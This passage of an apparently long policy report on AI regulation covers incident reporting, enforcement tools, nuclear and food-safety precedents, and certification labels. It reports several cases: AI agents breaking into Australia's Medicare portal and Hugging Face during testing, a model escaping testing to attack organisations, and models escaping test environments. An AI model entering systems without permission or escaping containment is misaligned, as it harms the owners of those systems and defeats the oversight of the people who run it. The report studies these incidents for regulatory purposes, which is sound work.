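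| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
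| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard by now |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Nobody noticed the breach while it was happening. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted its staff to search the records of billions of earlier training and test runs. An automated check of those records for agents entering systems without permission might have raised an alarm in June.

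OpenAI then kept the information to itself for about four weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologises for both the intrusion and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The flaw stayed open in the meantime, and someone with worse intentions could have used it, although wanting to wait for a complete account is understandable. SB 53 deals with this problem by letting a developer file a first report and amend it later.

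The government lost nearly two more weeks. OpenAI had described the problem as a vulnerability and sent its message to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and at first handled the message much like any other tip. No official was responsible for receiving reports that an AI company's agent had broken into a government computer, so staff passed the message slowly up from one office to the next. The released messages also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

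Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and said the country's network had not been compromised more broadly. The public learned of the incident more than three months after it happened. Over half of that time passed before OpenAI noticed it, so no reporting deadline could have shortened that part of the delay.

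Australia had no law on AI incidents, but the other laws would probably not have helped much. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. It would be hard to call reading some settings files "serious harm" under the EU's definition. According to ABC News, Australia's planned regulator is supposed to get rapid notice of "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. That wording would cover the Medicare breach, but it could also cover thousands of trivial events, such as a chatbot ignoring a request to be brief, so the government will have to specify which events it wants reported. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer would be a sensible place to start, whether or not it caused damage.

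### Signs that monitoring is failing

When a regulator receives no incident reports, few of the possible explanations are reassuring. Companies may not be looking for incidents, the legal definition may exclude nearly all of them, or staff may fear the consequences of reporting. Even safe industries have near misses, and American aviation, one of the safest, produces tens of thousands of reports. A lack of reports is most suspicious when journalists and victims keep finding incidents that the regulator had not heard about.

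Late reports are easier to judge if someone publishes when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the regulator. A long delay before discovery means that the company's monitoring is weak, while a long delay between discovery and reporting means that it knew and kept quiet. Laws that count the reporting deadline from discovery, as SB 53 does, also give careless companies an advantage, because a company that never looks for incidents has no deadline to miss. Inspectors therefore need to ask how quickly each company searches its records.

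A regulator can also receive reports on time and fail to act on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board then found, in data the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had, that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the crash. A regulator can show that it acts on reports by recording what it did about each serious one and how long that took, and by having someone outside the team that handles reports review the unresolved ones.

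From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so this summary may give outsiders their first official count and a small test of the state's system. The governor's office has referred to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If the official count is close to zero, the most likely explanation is that the law required companies to report very little.

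## Acting on what is found: corrections, fines and orders to stop

A regulator that discovers a fault can do anything from phoning the company to closing it down. Most faults call for a mild response. If an AI company files an incident report two days late because an employee was ill, a reminder is enough. Taking that company to court would leave officials less time to pursue a competitor that hid an incident.

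The best-known account of how to choose a response comes from Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. Under their approach, called responsive regulation, officials start with persuasion and get tougher only if the company doesn't fix the problem. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), arranges the responses in a pyramid, widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. Ayres and Braithwaite say each field needs its own steps, and the right-hand column adapts theirs to AI.

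| Step | What it could mean for an AI developer |
| --- | --- |
| Persuasion | An examiner explains the fault and agrees a date for fixing it |
| Warning letter | The regulator records the breach and states what will follow |
| Civil penalty | The company pays a fine |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors charge the company, or a manager who lied to inspectors |
| Temporary suspension | The company takes a model out of service until it has fixed the fault |
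| Loss of licence | The company may no longer offer frontier models |

### When persuasion works

One argument for starting gently comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated game in which a company can gain by cheating a trusting regulator, but both sides do worse in a long fight than if they cooperate. A good strategy for the regulator is tit for tat, which means cooperating first, punishing a company that cheats, and cooperating again once the company complies. A company that always cheats can then exploit the regulator's trust only once.

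Braithwaite gave the same advice after interviewing executives and watching inspections. He found that most business people want both to make money and to obey the law. Those who care mainly about money exploit a regulator that only persuades, while those who intend to comply resent one that punishes first. Friendly inspectors also learned more. Mine safety managers sometimes took an inspector aside and asked him to insist on repairs that head office had refused to pay for. An AI regulator needs similar help from engineers who know what is in a company's logs.

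Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking company that officials will deal with only once. This matters less for frontier developers, which deal with regulators regularly. A bigger problem is that some AI failures may be too serious to give officials a second chance. If a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, officials have to start near the top of the enforcement pyramid.

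Fines can fail too. Some nursing-home owners resented official instructions so much that they let regulators close their businesses rather than comply. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that regulators need powers to remove a company's ability to do harm as well as to make harm expensive. An AI company founder who believes he must build superintelligence before anyone else might consider almost any fine worth paying.

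### Why an extreme power may go unused

Some regulators can revoke a licence but have few other powers. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that officials can justify it only for extraordinary offences. The station knows this, so it can ignore officials' complaints about ordinary offences.

Suppose closure would cost a company €1 billion, but officials would order it for only one breach in 1,000. The company's expected loss from closure is then €1 million per breach. If officials impose a €20 million fine for half of all breaches, the expected loss is €10 million, so the smaller penalty deters ten times as much.

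The extreme power is still useful in reserve. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite describes a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers they hardly ever used. Oil and gas regulators, for example, could stop production on a rig at huge cost. He suggests that companies listen to mild requests from such agencies because they know what could follow. But he calls the idea tentative, and the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency that never uses its strongest power may be persuasive, or the industry may have captured it, and its enforcement record would look the same either way.

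Later evidence supports combining measures more clearly than it supports moving up the pyramid step by step. In a 2016 review of research on corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found that combinations of measures deterred offences more consistently than single ones. Regulators have often found gradual escalation hard to carry out.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. One week later, the NRC ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), over a period of at least five months, operators and supervisors had at times slept or neglected their duties, and managers knew or should have known.

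The NRC acted because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, although no equipment had failed (order reproduced in Lochbaum, 2018, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). Milder measures had already failed to fix the plant's management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that Peach Bottom had received eight violation notices since 1970 and that its operator had paid $485,000 in penalties, according to a summary of GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*.

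The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history, and fining 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. The shutdown cost the company far more. By the time the commissioners voted in 1989 to let the plant restart, the company had spent about $250 million on modifications, replacement electricity and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. It had also retrained the operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

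### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001, workers at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. It warned that an earlier shutdown could be expensive and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

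GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that in September, NRC staff concluded that the plant would fail four of the five safety principles they were using if it ran into 2002 without an inspection. They drafted an order to shut it down. In late November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could offer anything to prevent it.

FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

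After the February shutdown, workers found that corrosion had made a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

The NRC could have ordered a shutdown if the tubes were leaking, because its rules did not allow any leak there. But officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by inspecting the tubes with the reactor shut down. GAO called this a Catch-22. The NRC did not have this problem at Peach Bottom, where witnesses could see that operators were asleep.

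The NRC's inspector general criticised the decision in December 2002 and found that the NRC had made it largely to save FirstEnergy money. The NRC's chairman disagreed in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He replied that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be the size and type they had predicted. He added that the staff did not know about the hole in the lid and that it was unfair to judge them by what came out later.

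He was right that the officials who made the decision should be judged on what they knew. But they lacked information that their own agency had, because the NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and had not fully reported them.

The two sides also disagreed about the risk. GAO reported that the NRC had put the yearly chance of a tube failure at about 1 in 50, and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of core damage of roughly 1 in 18,500. The NRC (2004) replied that its estimate had been ten times lower, about 1 in 200,000. On the NRC's colour scale for inspection findings, GAO's figure would be yellow and the NRC's would be white.

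### What the two decisions did to the NRC's standing

The Peach Bottom order showed other companies that the NRC would shut down a plant over its staff's conduct. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found that the NRC's steps before the restart appeared reasonable, but that the agency needed criteria for such decisions. Little direct evidence shows how the order affected public confidence. It probably helped, but people had reason to ask why the NRC had needed a tip to discover a habit that had lasted for months.

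The threat of another such order faded. In 2004, GAO noted that Peach Bottom was still the only operating plant that the NRC had ever ordered to shut down. Three years later, the NRC heard that security guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. The owner denied this when the NRC asked, and NRC inspectors then reported that the guards were attentive. In September 2007, a television station broadcast videos of guards asleep. The NRC issued a white finding and no fine. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argues that the cases of the sleeping guards and the sleeping reactor operators were alike and deserved the same response. The guards posed a less immediate danger than the operators, but that doesn't explain why the NRC accepted the owner's denial.

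Davis-Besse damaged the NRC's reputation. GAO concluded that the process behind the decision lacked credibility, and an Ohio congressman accused the NRC of joining FirstEnergy in putting profits above public safety. Officials in the county around the plant asked the NRC to show residents how it would change its own safety culture. Some of the criticism went too far. ENR, an engineering magazine, quoted a senior member of the inspector general's office as saying that the office's report had never concluded that staff sacrificed safety.

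These accusations were hard to answer because the NRC had not recorded the meeting where it made the decision and took a year to explain its reasons. GAO therefore could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable. Even if the staff were right about the cracks, people outside the agency could not know whether the staff had good reasons for the decision.

The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, its largest fine ever, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The NRC also changed its inspections and training. But it rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, saying its existing guidance was enough.

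An AI regulator could face the same problem of proof if it suspects a model is dangerous but needs the company's logs, or a pause in the model's use, to find out. The law should let the regulator order a short pause for an inspection when it has good reason for concern, without first proving a breach.

### The EU's power to restrict and fine

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a range of increasingly severe powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and access, and tell a company to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

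A company that breaks the rules or refuses these demands faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The first serious test of enforcement may come soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. The investigations would concern the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had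 already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient.

### Does the law cover research tests?

The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. On their reading, the AI Office could not act against a company that let an unreleased model attack strangers during a test. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse, might still apply.

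People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The act gives this view some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test in the real world and that their models escaped from a closed exercise.

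The Commission has the better argument where a company was testing a model it already sold, or a closely related one, but its case is weaker for an entirely new model. A court may have to decide this, but lawmakers could settle it faster by stating that the exemption ends when a model gets into someone else's computer.

### When a fine is cheaper than safety

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is 3% of that, or €600 million. Suppose the AI Office has a 10% chance of detecting and proving a breach. The expected penalty is then

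0.10 × €600 million = €60 million

If the company can save €100 million by cutting corners, it gains €40 million on average, even if it always receives the maximum fine when caught. To remove the gain, the AI Office would have to catch more than one breach in six, or lawmakers would have to raise the maximum fine above 5% of turnover. The real expected penalty is probably lower than €60 million, since a fine has to reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

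A ban on sales can cost more than a fine, as the Peach Bottom shutdown did. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it €1 billion in sales. Executives may also fear for their reputation. Many of those Braithwaite interviewed cared deeply about bad publicity even when it had not hurt profits. But a company that hopes to dominate a huge market by releasing a model first might accept both risks.

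### Why stopping AI is harder than stopping a reactor

A reactor stays in one place, so a regulator can shut it down by giving its operator an order. A developer can also switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone may have a copy. A regulator can order websites to remove the files and forbid businesses to use them, but criminals will keep their copies. Recalling the model would therefore achieve little, so any decision to stop it has to come before release.

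If thousands of hospitals and banks depend on a model, switching it off overnight could do more harm than the fault itself. FirstEnergy's warning about power shortages shows how a company can use this dependence to argue for delay. A regulator can keep the threat of a shutdown credible by requiring important customers to have a fallback and by preparing narrower orders. These could block new customers, disable the model's access to the internet, or make the company go back to an earlier version.

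In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, until it had made changes to privacy and age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, and determined users could still reach ChatGPT.

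OpenAI was also a foreign company, as most frontier developers are to most countries. The EU can pressure these companies because they want to sell to Europeans, but a small country has less leverage, and a developer may leave. A sales ban also doesn't prevent internal deployment abroad, so it would not have stopped the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The stop powers in the bills before Congress would therefore also protect people in countries such as Britain, which has no such power.

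### Hearings and appeals

A company needs a fair chance to answer before it pays a large fine. At Peach Bottom, the company and each operator had 30 days to admit or deny the violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. An NRC spokesman said the fines would stand unless the accused showed they had not broken the rules. This was a heavy burden of proof, especially for individual operators who could not easily afford a lawyer.

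Under the AI Act, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Such cases can take many years, during which an AI company could release dozens of models. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the litigation over that decision ended only in 2024, when Intel won.

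An order to stop a dangerous model cannot wait for a full trial, so it should take effect at once and expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel extends it. Challenging a decision in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend it, but a company can ask a judge to suspend it. The regulator should have to publish its reasons and keep a record of the evidence, with trade secrets removed from the public version. The order should also specify what the company must do before it can resume. When the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, it had no criteria for what should happen after a shutdown, which made it harder to tell whether the plant was restarting too early or too late.

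## Telling the public what was found

A regulator's decision to approve or stop a model helps the public only if people hear about it and understand what it means. Most people will spend only a few seconds on it. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans won't open a 200-page report, but might glance at a notice in the waiting room or remember a headline. A regulator can offer that patient six kinds of information.

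| What the regulator publishes | What people can learn from it | How it can mislead them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | Whether anyone may use the system | A system that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily |
| Grade | How the system compares with others | Examiners may have grown generous |
| Public register | Whether anyone has examined the system, and when | A missing entry could mean a refusal, a queue or an exemption |
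| Name of the official in charge | Who has to answer for the decision | That person may have had little say in it |
| Plain account of the decision | The reasons for it and the remaining doubts | The writer may have left out awkward evidence |
| News of refusals and withdrawals | Whether the regulator uses its powers | Many withdrawals may mean that earlier checks failed |

Grades are useful mainly to people who can choose between systems. A job applicant cannot ask an employer to switch to a program with a better grade, so she has more use for a pass or fail result and the name of someone she can complain to.

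### Behaviour that builds or erodes trust

In Knowles and Richards's theory, people judge an institution partly by how its representatives behave in public. Those representatives include company staff and lawmakers as well as regulators. Their table lists behaviour that should build or erode trust under each of the three dimensions of an institution: power to enforce, norms upheld by sanctions, and shared signs. The right-hand column below adds an AI example for each kind of behaviour.

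| Dimension | Effect on trust | Behaviour | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to enforce | Builds | Stressing that people control AI, and mentioning the documentation that outsiders audit | A regulator announces that its examiners read a model's training records and can halt its release |
| Power to enforce | Erodes | Grand promises about the future, and explanations of a model's inner workings aimed at the public | A company answers questions about a dangerous fault by predicting that its next model will cure cancer |
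| Norms | Builds | Celebrating good AI and the removal of bad AI, and displaying certificates together with how strict the process was | A regulator publishes the name of a model it refused and the reason |
| Norms | Erodes | Hiding untrustworthy AI, and letting many organisations certify themselves | Six developers each award their own models a safety badge |
| Shared signs | Builds | Explaining what "trustworthy" means and relating it to what worries people | A notice about a hiring program explains how examiners checked it for bias against older applicants |
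| Shared signs | Erodes | Giving purely technical reasons for trust, and dwelling on conflicting definitions of fairness | A spokesman replies to the same applicants with a benchmark score |

Knowles and Richards adapted the table from earlier work on institutions and did not test it on the public. Some of its advice could also produce trust that a regulator has not earned. Officials who stress that people control AI would mislead the public if models kept breaking out of test environments. And if experts disagree about what counts as fair, applicants have a right to know, even if it unsettles them. Knowles and Richards say that certificates build trust only if they represent genuine auditing, and the same condition should apply to the rest of the table.

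Publicising the removal of bad products may also fail to reassure people. *Americans' Confidence in Food Safety Drops to New Low* (Saad, 2026) reports record lows in Americans' confidence in both the safety of groceries and the government's ability to ensure it, while more people were avoiding certain foods after recalls. The poll cannot show that the recalls caused the fall in confidence. But a recall means that a bad product has already reached the shops, so it is evidence of a failure as well as a response. A regulator that blocks an AI model before release can more easily present the decision as a success.

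### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Simple grades for something customers cannot see have been used longest in restaurant hygiene. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest inspection on a card in the window, and the first cards appeared in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

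Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined three years of inspections with tax records and hospital admissions, and found three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

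Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might have risen because inspectors were marking more leniently, so they relied on the drop in hospital admissions for illness as evidence that kitchens were cleaner.

The illness finding became famous. According to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates the researchers identified. New York City budgeted $3.2 million for its scheme.

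Ho and colleagues had planned to measure hospital admissions in a grading experiment around Seattle. Their calculations suggested that admissions were too rare and erratic to reveal even a 20% effect, so they re-examined why Los Angeles had been different. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law.

The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state a few years before the grades. Its main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Los Angeles introduced its cards as the outbreak was ending, and illness was also falling in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing about restaurant grades. Orange County, for example, had no grades at all:

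| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. It produced nearly the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

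Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They found that illness in Los Angeles still fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. One possible explanation, they wrote, is that the grades also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. A restaurant chain might, for instance, have cleaned up all its kitchens at once. But the outbreak explains the figures better, since it is hard to see why the grades would have cut salmonella by 41% in Orange County in 1998 and by only 20% in Los Angeles itself.

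Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and customers do seem to respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp displayed hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A plain warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second one. But without the evidence on illness, nobody can be sure how much of the rise in Los Angeles's scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

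### Grade inflation

Restaurant inspectors in San Diego became lenient. Ho, in *Fudging the nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in the city, which had graded restaurants for decades, received an A. New York's inspectors scored so inconsistently that a restaurant's result at one inspection was a poor guide to its result at the next.

Inspectors have a reason to grade generously, because a B angers the owner and nobody complains about an undeserved A. AI examiners would face more pressure to do so, since a low grade could cost a developer billions and the developer can afford to dispute every point. If every frontier model gets an A, the public can't tell from the grades whether the regulator is strict or lax.

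Ho recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can check how well the grading works. Britain publishes its restaurant ratings in the Food Standards Agency's *Download ratings data*, a file that any journalist or programmer can analyse. An AI regulator could publish each year how many models received each grade, and have a second team regrade a random sample without seeing the original grades.

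A single grade for a frontier model could also hide a serious danger. If a model is excellent at protecting privacy but terrible at refusing to help with cyberattacks, averaging the two would make it look acceptable. Regulators could avoid this by requiring models to pass on each serious danger and using grades only for less important qualities, such as how often a model gets facts wrong.

### What compulsory display changed in Britain

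Since 2010, food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have received a hygiene rating from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"). Local inspectors base it on how staff handle food, the condition of the premises and how the business manages food safety. An owner who disagrees can appeal, publish a reply or ask for another inspection. Businesses have had to display their ratings in Wales since 2013 and in Northern Ireland since 2016, but display is still voluntary in England.

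Mystery shoppers visited 1,348 businesses in late 2024 for the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme Audit of Display and Business Survey*. They saw a rating sticker at 94% of businesses in Wales, 90% in Northern Ireland and 72% in England. The English figure had risen from 55% in 2017, although businesses there did not have to display their ratings. Businesses with high ratings are much more likely to display them. In England, almost three-quarters of businesses with a 5 displayed it, compared with 45% of those with a 4, 31% of those with a 3, and a quarter of those with 0 to 2, according to Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (2020). A local official told researchers for the Food Standards Agency that owners were "only interested in displaying the 5 stickers".

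An empty window gives customers only a weak warning of a poor rating. Suppose that out of 1,000 English businesses, 700 have a 5, 180 have a 4, 90 have a 3 and 30 have a lower rating. At those display rates, about 365 have no sticker, and only 22 or 23 of them have a rating below 3. An empty window therefore raises the chance of a poor rating from 3% to about 6%. Because most businesses without a sticker have a rating of 3 or higher, the poorly rated ones are hard to pick out. If publication were voluntary, AI developers with bad results could also avoid notice by withholding them.

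Compulsory display gives customers more information, but it is less certain whether it also improves hygiene. The Welsh Government's *Record number of food businesses achieving top hygiene ratings across Wales* (2023) reports that 71% of Welsh food businesses had the top rating of 5, up from 44% ten years earlier. The agency's chief scientific adviser credited compulsory display with better compliance, according to IFST's *Chief Scientific Adviser's report confirms that mandatory display of FHRS drives up food safety compliance*. But the same report put the share with a 5 across the whole scheme at 67%, and most of those businesses were in England, where display is not compulsory. Ratings can therefore be high without compulsion, and more lenient marking could explain part of the rise in Wales. Whitworth (2026), in *FSAI backs display of food hygiene ratings*, reports that Ireland's food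 safety authority has now recommended a national scheme, though it is years from starting.

The British scheme also has lessons for an AI register. About 7% of the stickers on display in England did not match the official database, so some customers were relying on an old or wrong rating. Only 3% of English businesses with a website or social media page showed their rating there. An AI notice should appear inside the product, where people will see it, and should update from the regulator's live register when the approval changes.

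A register also has to distinguish systems that examiners have passed from those they have not yet examined. *15% of UK food manufacturers await hygiene inspection* (West, 2026) shows how large the second group can be, even in a well-established scheme.

### The Food Standards Agency after BSE

The agency behind these ratings was created because public trust had collapsed. In 1986 government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in British cattle. The ministry responsible for food safety also promoted farming, and ministers repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government admitted that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal human brain disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain.

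An official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Officials had feared that people would overreact to any hint of danger, so they tried to reassure them. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the government announced the link to human disease in 1996.

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, while the inquiry was still working. Parliament gave it the job of protecting consumers and kept it out of the agriculture ministry. It was supposed to regain trust partly through openness:

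- **Open meetings.** The board makes decisions on policy in meetings that anyone can watch.
- **Published advice.** The agency can publish the advice it gives to ministers, so the public can see when a minister rejects it.
- **Admitting uncertainty.** Early on, scientists worried that BSE might have spread to sheep. The agency told the public that nobody had found it in British flocks but that it remained a theoretical risk. It did not advise people to stop eating lamb, and left them to decide.

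The statement about sheep is a good example for an AI regulator to follow. In it, the agency separated what scientists had found from what they could not rule out, and told people what it recommended in the meantime. An AI regulator could write that examiners have not seen a model sabotage its safeguards, that the model may have recognised that it was being tested, and that hospitals should keep a doctor checking its work.

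Surveys since then suggest that most people who know the Food Standards Agency trust it. In the twelfth wave of a tracking survey by the agency, 66% of those who had heard of it trusted it to do its job and 7% distrusted it. *Public Attitudes Tracker survey results published* reports that by February 2018, 70% trusted the agency to do its job and 75% trusted it to tell the truth. A newer survey, which asks only people with at least some knowledge of the agency, found that 72% trusted it in the eighth wave and 78% in another. The agency's *Food and You 2 Wave 11 key findings* reports that trust declined during the seventh to ninth waves.

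These figures begin long after the BSE crisis, so they cannot show how much trust the agency won back or whether its openness was the reason. Few people have probably watched a board meeting, since in the eighth wave only 7% said they knew a lot about the agency, and 32% had heard of it but knew nothing about it. Open meetings may still help indirectly, because journalists and campaigners can attend and raise the alarm. But they don't make a regulator good at finding fraud. The Irish authority, not the British one, announced in January 2013 that it had found horse DNA in beefburgers on sale in both countries.

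People are also using the agency's information more. In 2025, 55% of respondents said they had checked a business's hygiene rating, compared with between 41% and 44% in the previous four years, according to the Food Standards Agency. This is better evidence that a public notice is useful than answers to a general question about trust, because it concerns something people did.

### Certification labels for AI

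Researchers have begun to test whether a label could work for AI as a sticker does for a restaurant. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues ran one of the first such studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, chosen to resemble the general population, about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Respondents rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it, with and without a label certifying that auditors had checked it.

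The label raised trust and willingness to use the system, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but they were less convinced that it could show whether the AI would perform well.

In a later, less encouraging experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust rose only among people who already trusted the organisation that issued the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews with people who work with AI about labels modelled on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. They liked the labels' simplicity, and their trust depended largely on how usable the label was and how credible they found the body behind it. They disagreed about whether companies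 should be allowed to certify themselves.

Together these studies suggest that a new AI regulator cannot create trust just by designing a badge, because people may ignore the badge until they have a reason to trust the regulator. This fits the theory of Knowles and Richards, who give little weight to voluntary schemes like Denmark's data ethics seal and Malta's certification for AI because companies join them to benefit their own reputations.

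None of the studies can show whether a label leads people to trust the right systems. Scharowski and colleagues measured how people reacted to a label in imagined situations, and a dishonest label might have produced the same reactions. A better experiment would give participants real systems, some good and some bad, with labels from both a strict and a lenient certifier. If people relied more on the bad systems once the lenient certifier had labelled them, the label would be harmful.

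### The expectation gap

Even an honest label can mislead people who read too much into it. Accountants have worried about this since the 1970s and call it the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what auditors think they promise. In a clean audit report, auditors give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no large errors, but many people take it to mean that the company is healthy and free of fraud. Auditors check samples and can miss a clever fraud, and a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt.

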